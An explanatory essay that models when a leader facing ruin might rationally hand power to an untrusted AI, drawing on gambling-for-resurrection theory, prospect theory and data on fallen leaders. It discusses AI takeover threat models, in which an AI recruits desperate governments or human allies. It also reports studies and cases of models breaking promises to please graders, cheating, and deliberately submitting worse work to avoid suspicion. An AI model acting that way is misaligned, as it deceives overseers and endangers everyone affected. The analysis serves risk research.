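# Why facing ruin makes empowering an untrusted AI look rational to a decision-maker

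## The problem and where the idea comes from

Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky course because success would rescue the chooser, while failure would leave them little worse off than they already expect to be. Writers on banking used the phrase for insolvent lenders, and political scientists later applied it to leaders who are losing wars. By the same reasoning, a ruler, a general or the head of a company who faces ruin might rationally hand real power to an AI system that nobody can vouch for, knowing the danger.

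Suppose a president is losing a civil war. The rebels will probably reach the capital in three weeks. They have shot every minister they captured, and the president expects to be shot too. An AI system offers to break into the rebels' communications, fly the army's remaining drones and plan supply better than the general staff does. To do this, it would need control of the drones, the military network and much of the treasury. The president's engineers have tested the system for days and it did everything they asked, but none of them can say what it would do once it had that control.

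The president is dealing with an untrusted AI, meaning one that might be misaligned when nobody can verify whether it is. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An untrusted AI may turn out to be perfectly loyal, but the president has no way to find out beforehand. Accepting the offer means enlisting the AI, which is giving it, in return for its help, enough power (weapons, infrastructure, command, money) to change the outcome of the contest. Letting the same system translate intercepted radio traffic would not count as enlisting it if the rebels would win regardless.

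The worst result of enlisting an untrusted AI would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described such an outcome in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he spoke of AI systems that "call the shots" and of people who would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after.

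A president who expected a quiet retirement would have good reason to fear an AI takeover, but the president in this example expects to be dead within the month. If the AI stays loyal, the president lives and keeps power. If it does not, the president probably dies, which was already the expected outcome. In what follows, "ruin" means an outcome so bad for the decision-maker that further losses hardly matter to them. Execution, long imprisonment and conquest can all amount to ruin, and so can insolvency for a firm. But a president who has children in the capital, or who cares about the country, still has plenty to lose. The rebels, the civilians and the neighbouring states do not face the president's execution, so a takeover would be a new loss for them, and perhaps far larger than any loss they could suffer in the war.

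### From insolvent lenders to losing wars

By 1990 the phrase was already current among people who studied the collapse of American savings and loan institutions, also called thrifts. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, treated it as an existing label. A surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 had wiped out the industry's net worth, measured at market prices, and regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open. The owners of such a thrift had "little or nothing to lose" from a high-risk investment because the thrift was already insolvent. If the investment paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners kept the gain. If it failed, the federal deposit insurer, backed by taxpayers, covered the additional loss.

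Three years later Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. They formally model a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the constituency) must rely on another (the agent, here its head of state) who knows more and may want something different. Foreign intervention makes this problem acute because the head of state has much better information than the public. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) explain that the leader in this model, unlike the voters, knows the likely outcome of the conflict and whether the leader is by type adventurous or timid.

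Voters in that position can judge a war only by how it went, not by whether it was a sensible idea at the time. Downs and Rocke show that even when judging by outcomes is the best rule available, voters will sometimes remove a capable leader who had bad luck, or a well-meaning one who made the best possible decision in a hard case. The rule is still useful because the prospect of dismissal deters leaders from reckless wars.

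Once a war is going badly, though, the same rule pushes the other way. Suppose voters dismiss any leader who comes home beaten, and suppose that fighting on has one chance in ten of turning the war around. Stopping now means certain dismissal. Fighting on gives the leader a 10% chance of keeping office, and soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the cost in the other nine cases. A public that knew everything the leader knew would end the war. The leader continues it. Downs and Rocke call this effect paradoxical, because it comes from the very mechanism that was supposed to keep leaders cautious. (Voters' ignorance turns out not to be essential: Goemans and Fey get risky wars from a model in which nobody hides anything.)

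The president's choice differs from these older cases in at least two ways. First, the president stands to lose their life, rather than an office like Downs and Rocke's leader, which should make the gamble more tempting. Second, an enlisted AI might have aims of its own, unlike a speculative property loan or another year of fighting. This puts the president in the position of Downs and Rocke's voters, who rely on an agent whose knowledge and type they cannot observe and judge it by its results. So far, the president has only a few days of test results to go on.

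The idea that an AI system might seek out decision-makers facing ruin is at least ten years old. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor imagined a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) that sends copies of its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments, ideally ones "who have little to lose and a ...". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage in explaining why humans could not simply switch such a system off. The researcher Carl Shulman has sketched a scenario in which AI systems make offers to states. Christiano gave a similar warning in his Toronto lectures, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. He said that a system working against a company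 or a government could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals against one another.

### How far anyone can trust an AI system in late 2026

If engineers could inspect an AI system and certify its goals, the president's problem would mostly go away. They cannot yet do this, partly because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that shares its developers' goals and a model whose only goal is a high score will both score well, and they will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

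In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different large set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test and adjust its behavior. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

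The models were snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier snapshot were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. The late snapshot had broken promises about as often, close to 87% of the time, before it saw any of the documents.

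These snapshots come from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and the tests covered only coding tasks, so the percentages do not carry over to products that people use. Højmark and colleagues also collect related signs from newer systems. The evaluator METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested on the same setup. Anthropic has documented a Claude Mythos model that obtained the answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

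For the president, the 9% is the more troubling number. A model that keeps its promise nine times in ten looks trustworthy, but in this experiment its good conduct depended on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may please its graders only to protect some other goal, and that it then has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect it. Enlisting an AI brings about this change, because the people who used to grade it now depend on it for their survival. More testing beforehand may not help much. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

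Some experts on the technology are very pessimistic. Christiano opened his lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He gave it roughly even odds if development continues as fast as possible, but hoped the true figure was lower because governments would step in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for next year alone as about 10%. In an interview a few days after the lectures, summarised by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he also said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. These are one expert's judgements, and nobody has a method for checking them, but they make it hard to believe that the president's engineers could settle the matter in the three weeks they have left.

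James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, is much less worried. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He also asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues report his view but dispute it, replying that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable. Viruses were once hard to conceive of, and biological warfare became a real risk.

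If Fearon is right, an AI system would be less useful to a leader against a nuclear-armed enemy, and it would also have more trouble overpowering the nuclear states afterwards. His argument is less reassuring about the civil war, where the rebels have no submarines and a modest advantage in drones and codebreaking might decide the outcome. It also leaves open whether the system is loyal. On this, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

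### What the argument has to rest on

No leader is known to have enlisted a misaligned AI. The nearest precedent that Rendall and colleagues mention is the Soviet "dead hand", a system to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and they suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But the dead hand had no goals of its own and could not have offered anyone a bargain. The argument therefore has to rest on models and on analogies with people who gambled when they had little left to lose.

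The argument depends on how bad a leader's prospects must be before the gamble beats ordinary defeat, and how likely an AI takeover must be before even a doomed leader should refuse. It also matters whether rulers who expect prison or death take wilder risks than rulers who can retire, and how much they care about what happens after they are gone. Failing banks have a long record of desperate bets. Do competitors who fall behind in a technology race, or AI companies that are running out of money, make similar ones?

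An AI that knows a leader is desperate can ask for more, and it is not obvious what would make it keep its promises after the victory. People usually try to stop dangerous conduct by threatening punishment, but it is unclear what anyone could threaten a condemned president with. How much of the danger falls on people who had no say in the decision? And how likely is it that every such leader refuses the AI's offer, when one acceptance might be enough to create the danger?

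## How ruin changes the decision

The president with three weeks left can fight on with human help alone or enlist the AI, and the outcome of either choice is uncertain. Economists usually compare such options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Applying that method here takes four numbers.

Surviving in power counts as 1 for the leader. Ordinary defeat by the rebels, including whatever they then do to the leader, counts as 0. An AI takeover counts as minus *k*, so *k* measures how much worse the leader considers a takeover than ordinary defeat. If *k* is 0, the leader considers the two equally bad.

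Without the AI, the leader stays in power with probability *s* and otherwise suffers ordinary defeat, so fighting on is worth *s*.

With the AI, three things can happen. With probability *g*, the AI wins for the leader and stays loyal. With probability *t*, there is a takeover. Otherwise the AI fails to turn the war around and the rebels win after all. Enlisting is worth

*g* × 1 + (1 − *g* − *t*) × 0 + *t* × (−*k*) = *g* − *tk*

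and it pays when *g* − *tk* is greater than *s*. Rearranging gives a more useful form of the same rule. Enlisting pays when

*k* < (*g* − *s*) / *t*

The right-hand side is the break-even value of *k*. Its numerator is the extra chance of survival that the AI offers, and its denominator is the chance of takeover that comes with it.

### Three worked cases

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the rule behaves.

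| Leader | *s* | *g* | *t* | Enlisting pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.95 | 0.20 | any | never, unless *k* is negative |
| Doomed, takeover likely | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | *k* is below 0.36 |
| Doomed, takeover unlikely | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 | *k* is below 3.6 |

The secure leader would give up a 95% chance of survival for a 20% chance, and any risk of takeover makes the offer worse. The refusal hardly depends on the chance falling as low as 20%, which may seem odd for a strong leader. Suppose the AI is so capable that a takeover is the only thing that can go wrong, which makes *g* equal to 1 − *t*. Enlisting the AI is then worthwhile only if *t*(1 + *k*) is below 0.05. The leader can gain at most five percentage points of safety, so with *k* at 1, the takeover risk would have to be under 2.5%.

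Enlisting the AI raises the doomed leader's chance of survival by 18 percentage points. In the second row, it also brings a 50% chance of takeover, which the leader should accept only if *k* is below 0.36. Suppose the leader must choose between certain ordinary defeat and a draw that ends either in keeping power or in a takeover. A leader with *k* at 1 is indifferent when the draw is fifty-fifty. A leader with *k* at 0.36 is indifferent when the draw has a 26% chance of keeping power and a 74% chance of takeover. Only a leader at least that unconcerned about a takeover would enlist the AI. When *t* is high, then, even a doomed leader with very little concern about a takeover would refuse.

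In the third row the takeover risk is ten times smaller, so the break-even value is ten times larger. A leader who values staying in power at 1, defeat at 0 and a takeover at −3 would still accept, because accepting is worth 0.20 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.05 and fighting on is worth 0.02.

Safety work can therefore increase the chance of takeover. A doomed leader with *k* at 1 refuses a system with a 50% takeover risk, and so creates no danger. If engineers reduce the risk to 5%, the same leader accepts, and the world now faces a 5% chance of takeover. Leaders with *k* below 0.36 would have accepted either way, so for them the engineers' work only helps. Which effect is larger depends on how many leaders of each kind there are.

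### Ruin changes k as well as s

So far, ruin has affected the decision only through *s*, the leader's poor chances. It also changes *k*, because *k* is measured downward from ordinary defeat, which can mean anything from retirement on a pension to execution.

Suppose two leaders have the same poor chances, and on a rough scale both rate staying in power at 100, a comfortable retirement at 80, execution at 0 and an AI takeover at −20. The first leader can retire if defeated, so defeat is 20 points worse than power and takeover is 100 points worse than defeat, which makes *k* 5. The rebels will execute the second leader if they win, so the two gaps are 100 and 20, and *k* is 0.2. Both leaders dislike a takeover equally, but with the doomed leader's numbers from the table, the first refuses to empower the AI at both levels of takeover risk and the second accepts at both.

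The second leader has a truncated loss, which stops growing for the decision-maker past some point but may keep growing for other people. The truncation here is not quite complete, because the leader still finds a takeover slightly worse than execution. Real leaders meet very different fates after defeat, and their *k* might be much larger than 0.2, or even negative if they would rather see anyone but the rebels win.

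### Why losing leaders prefer a wide spread of outcomes

Goemans and Fey reach a similar result without assuming that leaders face execution. Leaders in their model have no special liking for risk and care only about holding office, valuing keeping it at 1 and losing it at 0. A leader needs the support of at least half of a "selectorate", the group whose backing keeps a leader in power. The better the war or crisis turns out, the more likely each member is to give that support.

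In the simplest version, the outcome *x* runs from 0 (total defeat) to 1 (total victory), and each member supports the leader with probability *x*. If the selectorate has *n* members, Goemans and Fey put the leader's chance of staying in office at approximately

Φ[√*n* (*x* − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 in the shape of a stretched S. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, because a badly beaten leader is finished whether the defeat was bad or terrible. It is nearly flat at the top as well, where the leader is already safe. In the middle, a small change in the outcome decides the leader's fate.

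Suppose a leader who is losing faces a selectorate of 200 people. A guaranteed outcome of 0.4 gives the leader about an 8% chance of staying in office. A coin toss between 0.3 and 0.5 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to 25%, because 0.5 gives the leader a 50% chance of staying and 0.3 is hardly worse for the leader than 0.4.

For a leader who is ahead, the same kind of coin toss is a mistake. A certain outcome of 0.6 gives a 92% chance of staying, and a toss between 0.5 and 0.7 gives only 75%. (The formula is approximate. An exact count would put the losing leader's 8% below 1%, which makes the coin toss look even better.)

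The losing leader can do far better than a coin toss. Goemans and Fey find the best gamble with a given average by drawing a straight line across the dip in the S-shaped curve and using the outcomes at its two ends. For the leader at 0.4, their formula gives roughly a 65% chance of reaching 0.61 and a 35% chance of total defeat at 0. This gamble raises the leader's chance of staying in office to about 62%. It includes the worst possible outcome because a leader who is out of office at 0.3 loses nothing personally by falling to 0.

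Goemans and Fey assume for convenience that a gamble leaves the country's average outcome unchanged, but they note that a leader who strictly prefers such a gamble would also accept one that lowers the average. The drop can be large. A gamble with a 10% chance of reaching 0.61 and a 90% chance of total defeat lowers the country's average outcome from 0.40 to about 0.06, yet it slightly raises the leader's chance of staying in office, from 8% to 9%.

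The selectorate would do better if it could promise not to punish leaders who started from a bad position. Goemans and Fey point out that nobody would believe the promise, because its members have no reason to keep the leader once the bad outcome has arrived.

In this model, the *k* of the lottery above is 0, because removal is equally bad for the leader however much of the country is left. Goemans and Fey suggest that later work drop this assumption, because leaders who fall after a total defeat could meet a much worse fate than those who fall after a moderate one. Dropping it would make *k* positive and the biggest gambles less attractive.

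The S-shape also assumes that supporters decide independently. With many independent supporters, a slight lead in average support becomes a near-certain majority. In practice, supporters watch one another and often desert together, which would flatten the curve and weaken a losing decision-maker's appetite for risk.

*A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) offers some outside evidence for the basic pattern. It reports a survey experiment on how compromise, war and foreign rhetoric affect approval of a president. In certain conflicts, approval followed a sense of fairness, so a president who wanted to maximise it would prefer an even division of whatever was in dispute and would take risks to avoid getting less. Aggressive words from the foreign leader made war more popular and compromise less so. Much less is at stake in approval than in survival, but the finding suggests that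 the risk-seeking part of the curve can begin at an unfair settlement, well short of defeat.

### Three reasons for the same gamble

Truncated losses are only one reason a losing leader might gamble. The leader might also develop a taste for risk when things go badly, or be too hopeful about the odds. Any of the three can lead the president to hand over the drones, but they need different remedies.

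Research on poverty offers a good model of truncated losses in isolation. It draws on a model of a small bird in winter that must eat enough by dusk to survive the night. A bird that has just enough should avoid risks, but one that is going to fall short should try the riskier feeding ground, because a safe meal that is too small will not save it.

De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, apply this to people trying to cover their basic needs. Their "desperation threshold" is the level of resources below which those needs go unmet. People below it have little more to lose and should gamble, while people just above it have a great deal to lose and should be especially careful. This difference comes only from the consequences of losing, since the taste for risk is the same on both sides of the threshold.

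The researchers tested the idea on 472 adults in France and Britain, who answered monthly surveys for up to a year. One question asked them to choose between a 50% chance of €800 and a smaller sum for certain. As people felt less secure about their home, job and basic subsistence, they first took fewer risks and then, when they felt least secure, took more. The pattern did not appear when the researchers instead measured income relative to unavoidable bills. If that holds for rulers, the president's own sense of being finished may matter more than the true state of the front. But nobody in the survey could lose money on these bets, so they only loosely resemble a desperate gamble.

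*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* found in an experiment that falling below such a threshold led participants to harm others by stealing, even though they had only a small cash bonus at stake.

#### A taste for risk when losing

In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, the cause is how people feel about losses. People judge an outcome against a reference point, usually how things stand now, and each further step away from that point matters less to them than the one before. Losing a second thousand dollars hurts less than losing the first. As a result, people tend to be cautious with gains and to gamble when they face a sure loss, a reversal called the reflection effect.

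Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes an example that Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon used in an article on why leaders favour war. You can lose $890 for certain, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is $10 worse on average, yet most people take it. Nobody in this example is near ruin and no floor limits the losses, so truncation cannot explain the choice.

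In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Pooling the countries, they reproduced the original result for 94% of the questions, though most effects were smaller. The reflection effect, which matters most for a losing leader, held up worst. It replicated 73% of the time across countries and questions, while the other main effects replicated everywhere. One comparison designed to show the reflection effect did so in only 16% of the countries, mainly because people in the other countries had no clear preference in either direction.

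A larger body of evidence points the same way on average. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people become less sensitive to each further loss. But the estimates varied enormously, much of the variation was unexplained, and the best single predictor of a result was the method used to measure it. *Replications will not help* objects that prospect theory fails to account for differences between individuals. This is a serious gap if we want to predict what one particular president will do.

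In the average estimate of Imai and colleagues, a loss feels about as bad as its size raised to the power 0.71. Suppose the president treats staying in power as the reference point, and that *k* describes how bad a takeover is before the curve softens it. The break-even value of *k* then rises from 0.36 to about 0.54 when *t* is 0.50, and from 3.6 to about 7.6 when *t* is 0.05. This taste for risk makes the gamble more attractive, particularly when a takeover is unlikely, but a president who strongly fears a takeover would still reject a 50% chance of one. These estimates come from experiments with money, and nobody knows whether they apply to someone facing a firing squad.

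Two other features of the theory complicate the prediction. First, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. With the averages from Imai and colleagues, a common form of the weighting curve gives a 5% chance a weight of about 12%, which would make the president more afraid of an unlikely takeover. Second, the prediction depends on the reference point, and Goemans and Fey remark that scholars of international relations have had trouble saying in advance where it lies. If the president still thinks of the palace as home, defeat is a loss and the theory predicts a gamble. If the president has already come to terms with dying, survival is a gain and only a takeover is a loss, so the theory predicts more caution.

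#### Wishful estimates

Hope can have the same effect without any unusual attitude to risk. Suppose *s* is 0.02 and the true values of *g* and *t* are 0.05 and 0.50. The break-even value of *k* is then only 0.06, and almost any leader should refuse. A president who believes that *g* is 0.20 and *t* is 0.05 will instead calculate 3.6. Overrating the AI's loyalty can cause both errors by itself, since it raises the president's estimate of *g* and lowers the estimate of *t*.

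Myerson (2021), in *Game Theory and the First World War*, a review of two books on that war, argues that leaders may gamble because large losses make relatively little difference to them, or because they overestimate the chance of a good result. He says groups in conflict can come to value loyalty over criticism and punish members who question the plan. Such a group may fight harder, which may be why the habit has survived, but it also takes worse gambles. Promotion can also add to the problem. In the First World War, generals who lacked a strong will to win were less likely to reach high command, so the people advising political leaders were not a random sample of military opinion.

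Laboratory studies are a poor guide to this kind of error. Imai and colleagues found little sign of general optimism or pessimism about probabilities, but participants in their studies were told the odds, whereas nobody can tell the president what *t* is.

The causes can also operate together. In *Reference Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) propose that a person's willingness to gamble depends both on how they feel about the sure thing they would give up and on how optimistic or pessimistic they are about the risk. Kahneman and Renshon likewise thought that leaders both dislike accepting certain losses and are overconfident when fighting starts.

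#### Telling the causes apart

An offer of safe exile is the most direct test for truncated losses. If a neighbouring state offers the president a villa and the president believes the offer, ordinary defeat no longer means ruin and *k* rises sharply, as it did for the leader who could retire. A president who was gambling because there was nothing left to lose should now stop. One who is sure that the AI will win has much less reason to leave. One who compares every outcome with life in the palace will still see the villa as a loss, and may still gamble to avoid it.

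If a taste for risk drives the decision, the wording of the options should affect it. Advisers could describe the same peace terms as giving up the north or as keeping the south. If the president gambles under the first description and settles under the second, neither truncated losses nor beliefs about the AI can easily explain the change, because the outcomes and the odds are identical. The theories also differ on how a leader who is losing but not yet ruined will act. Prospect theory predicts risk-taking as soon as the leader falls below the reference point, while the desperation threshold implies that a leader just above ruin will be the most careful.

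A written estimate from before the decision can show whether wishful thinking explains it. If the president privately wrote down 5% for *g* and 50% for *t* and went ahead anyway, overconfidence was not the reason. If the president wrote down a 90% chance of success, it probably was. A president who changes course after seeing a credible independent estimate was also acting on beliefs.

Even good records may not settle whether a decision was a deliberate gamble. The case study for the model is Germany's choice of unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917, and Goemans and Fey argue that German leaders knew they were gambling. According to Myerson, the historian Roger Ransom attributes much of that decision to overconfidence in the submarines. The political scientist Scott Wolford suggests that the Germans could reasonably have expected the United States to enter the war whatever they did,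 which would make the decision much less of a gamble.

### What the four numbers leave out

The rule compares enlisting the AI with fighting on as before, but a desperate president has other options. The army could stake everything on one night attack, or the president could beg a foreign power to send troops. Leaders in Goemans and Fey's model choose the best gamble available, so the AI should also be compared with the president's best alternative. Suppose the night attack has a 15% chance of saving the president. Replacing the 2% in the formula with 15% lowers the break-even values of *k* from 0.36 to 0.10 and from 3.6 to 1. If the president can slip across the border, and values life in exile at 0.25 on the scale where power is 1 and execution is 0, enlisting the AI is worse than exile even with no risk of takeover.

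Leaders can also gamble more than once. Goemans and Fey read much of Germany's conduct in the First World War as a series of growing gambles. A president with time for several attempts has a reason to try empowering the AI last, because a failed attack may leave something to bargain with, while an AI takeover is permanent by definition. The danger may therefore be greatest late in a collapse, when the other gambles have failed.

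Waiting can also have value. Suppose a president has a *k* of 0.3 and faces the doomed leader's *g* of 0.20 and *t* of 0.50. Enlisting today is worth 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. If another week of testing could halve *t*, perhaps because the engineers find a way to limit what the system controls, enlisting would then be worth 0.125. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance that the capital falls during the week is above 60%. But if the engineers can learn nothing from the tests, waiting only gives the rebels time to get closer.

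In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a similar calculation to humanity as a whole. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since without it everyone now alive will die of something. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. For the president, this would mean getting the AI ready, continuing to test it, and handing over the drones only when the rebels are close.

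In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against fixating on the specific numbers and adds that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. The comparison with surgery also fits the president less well than it fits humanity. A patient risks their own life in the hope of a cure, but the president would be putting everyone at risk for a cure that might save only the president.

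In this model, "rational" means rational for the leader. A farmer who would live much the same under the president or the rebels gains almost nothing from the president's extra 18 percentage points of survival, yet bears the whole risk of an AI takeover. A state that weighed everyone's interests would usually decide differently. The president may also need help from people who face different prospects. If the rebels would gladly employ the chief engineer, the engineer has good reason to withhold the passwords, because an AI takeover would be a disaster for the engineer and a rebel victory would not.

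A dying regime may badly misjudge *s*, even though it looks like the easiest of the four numbers to estimate because it concerns an ordinary war against human enemies. Officers who fear for their own positions have reason to report that the front is holding. If they convince the president that *s* is 0.25, then under the model the president should refuse the AI, because its *g* is only 0.20. Overestimating the army therefore discourages this particular gamble, unlike overestimating the AI, which encourages it.

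Panic has the opposite effect. Suppose the president's true chance of survival, *s*, is 12%, but the president panics and believes it is 2%. With *k* at 0.3 and *t* at 0.50, enlisting the AI looks worth 0.05, compared with 0.02 for fighting on, so the president accepts. By the president's own values, this is a mistake, because fighting on was worth 0.12. The mistake is hard to catch if the president relies on the AI to interpret reports from the front, because the estimate of *s* then comes from the system that is asking for control.

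## What happens to leaders who lose power, and whether they gamble to avoid it

Over the past century several hundred rulers have lost power by force, and political scientists have recorded what became of most of them. The president can use these records to check the AI's estimates of *s*, the leader's chance of surviving in power without the AI, and *k*, which depends on how bad defeat would be.

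### What happens after a leader falls

Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos*, describe a dataset on the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. For each country they identify the person who actually held power, usually the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state. Titles can mislead, so they treat Rafael Trujillo as the ruler of the Dominican Republic even between 1938 and 1942, when he was not formally president.

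They then record how each leader left office. A regular exit follows the country's own rules, as when a leader retires, reaches a term limit or loses an election. An irregular removal breaks those rules, usually through force or the threat of it, as in a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Leaders whom a foreign state removed directly have a separate category. If a foreign state only helped arrange a domestic coup, as with the one against Mossadegh in Iran, the case counts as an irregular removal.

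Finally, Goemans and colleagues record the leader's fate after leaving office as no punishment, exile, prison or death. They record only the worst outcome, counting house arrest as prison and shelter in a foreign embassy as exile. They stop after one year, so that any punishment probably reflects what the leader did in office. This cutoff excludes later events, so Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler who handed over the Chilean presidency in 1990, is recorded as unpunished, although British police arrested him in London eight years later.

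*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) used a version of these data covering 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. The fates of these leaders, excluding those who died or fell ill, were as follows.

| How the leader left | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit (1,298 leaders) | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Irregular removal (473 leaders) | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

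About 8% of the leaders who left office by the rules suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left in other ways. Only one leader in the first group was killed. Goemans argues that this is because people who have just seized power by force have good reason to stop the old leader from gathering supporters and taking it back.

The longer Archigos record has nearly the same figures, with 19% of irregularly removed leaders escaping punishment and 20% dying. Foreign states directly removed 72 leaders, of whom 78% were punished but only one died.

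These averages may apply less well to a president who is losing to rebels, because the 80% figure mostly describes coups. In Archigos's more detailed data on removals after 1918, 501 leaders lost office by irregular or foreign means. Their own armies drove out 260 of them and rebels only 54. Rebels who win a civil war have the same motive as coup leaders to get rid of a rival, and often more grievances. The president in the example also has better evidence than any average, since these rebels have shot every minister they captured. But a president who knew only that removal by force was coming should have thought exile more likely than execution, because exile was more than twice as common as death. The exile count includes leaders who chose to run.

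The danger also varies widely between countries. In Haiti, 64% of past leaders were punished after leaving office. Between December 1908 and July 1915, four of the country's presidents were exiled, one was imprisoned, one was executed, one died in an explosion and one was killed by a mob. One reason anyone would still want the job, Goemans and colleagues suggest, is that staying out of power was dangerous too, because whoever ruled might persecute a rival, while the presidency at least offered a chance to get rich. At the other extreme, they mention Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister who resigned over the Srebrenica massacre and went on to well-paid seats on company boards.

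Prominent leaders who have fallen since 2024 met a similar range of fates. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled to India in August 2024 during mass protests, and a tribunal in Dhaka later sentenced her to death in her absence. Bashar al-Assad flew to Russia that December as rebels took Damascus. US forces seized Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026 and took him to New York to face trial. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025 for declaring martial law, and he later went to jail even though he had left office lawfully. Four famous cases are not enough to revise the 80% figure, but al-Assad's position was the closest to the president's, and he eventually fled.

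### What losing a war does to a leader

Whether leaders gamble on war may depend on what they stand to lose by it. Goemans estimated the risks of regular exit and irregular removal separately, using 10,938 yearly records of leaders in office. Earlier studies had usually combined the two, which can hide differences between them. For example, a richer economy had no clear effect on the combined risk but was associated with a lower risk of irregular removal.

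Defeat, too, mainly raised a leader's risk of irregular removal, the kind that ends in exile, prison or death. In the year of a lost war, that risk was about eight times the peacetime level, other things being equal. A defeat in an international crisis that stopped short of war roughly doubled it. Neither kind of defeat clearly changed the risk of regular exit.

The next table shows the estimated chance of irregular removal for leaders who came to power irregularly. The "lost war" columns describe a leader who starts and loses a war within the first year.

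| Regime | Peace, after 1 year | Lost war, after 1 year | Peace, after 5 years | Lost war, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 16% | 40% | 36% | 66% |
| Mixed | 15% | 37% | 33% | 62% |
| Autocracy | 9% | 24% | 21% | 43% |
| Parliamentary democracy | 3% | 9% | 8% | 19% |

The increases are smaller than eightfold because starting a conflict, whatever its result, was associated with a lower risk of irregular removal. Goemans suggests the risk may be lower because the people most likely to plot a coup are busy at the front.

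Combining this table with the one on fates gives a rough estimate of a leader's personal risk. A mixed-regime leader who starts and loses a war has a 37% chance of irregular removal within a year. If the usual 80% of such removals end in punishment and 18% in death, the leader has about a 30% chance of being punished by this route and a 7% chance of being killed. These risks are serious, but far from the near-certain execution that makes *k* small.

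These results also undermine a simple version of gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke assumed that a leader in enough trouble would be no worse off after a defeat, and Goemans says the results refute this. But he also writes that leaders who fear irregular removal face truncated punishment, so a gamble might be worth it for them. Both claims can be true if the size of the gamble matters.

A leader of a transitional regime who came to power irregularly has a 73% chance of avoiding irregular removal for three years by staying at peace. Winning an international crisis raises that chance to 88%, and losing one lowers it only to 70%. If those are the only two outcomes, starting a crisis improves the leader's odds when the chance of winning it is above about 16%. In a full war, victory raises the figure to 90% but defeat cuts it to 42%, so the leader needs about a 64% chance of winning. A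 threatened leader may therefore have reason to start a crisis they will probably lose, but not a war they will probably lose. The estimates for victory in war are very uncertain, so the 64% is only a rough guide.

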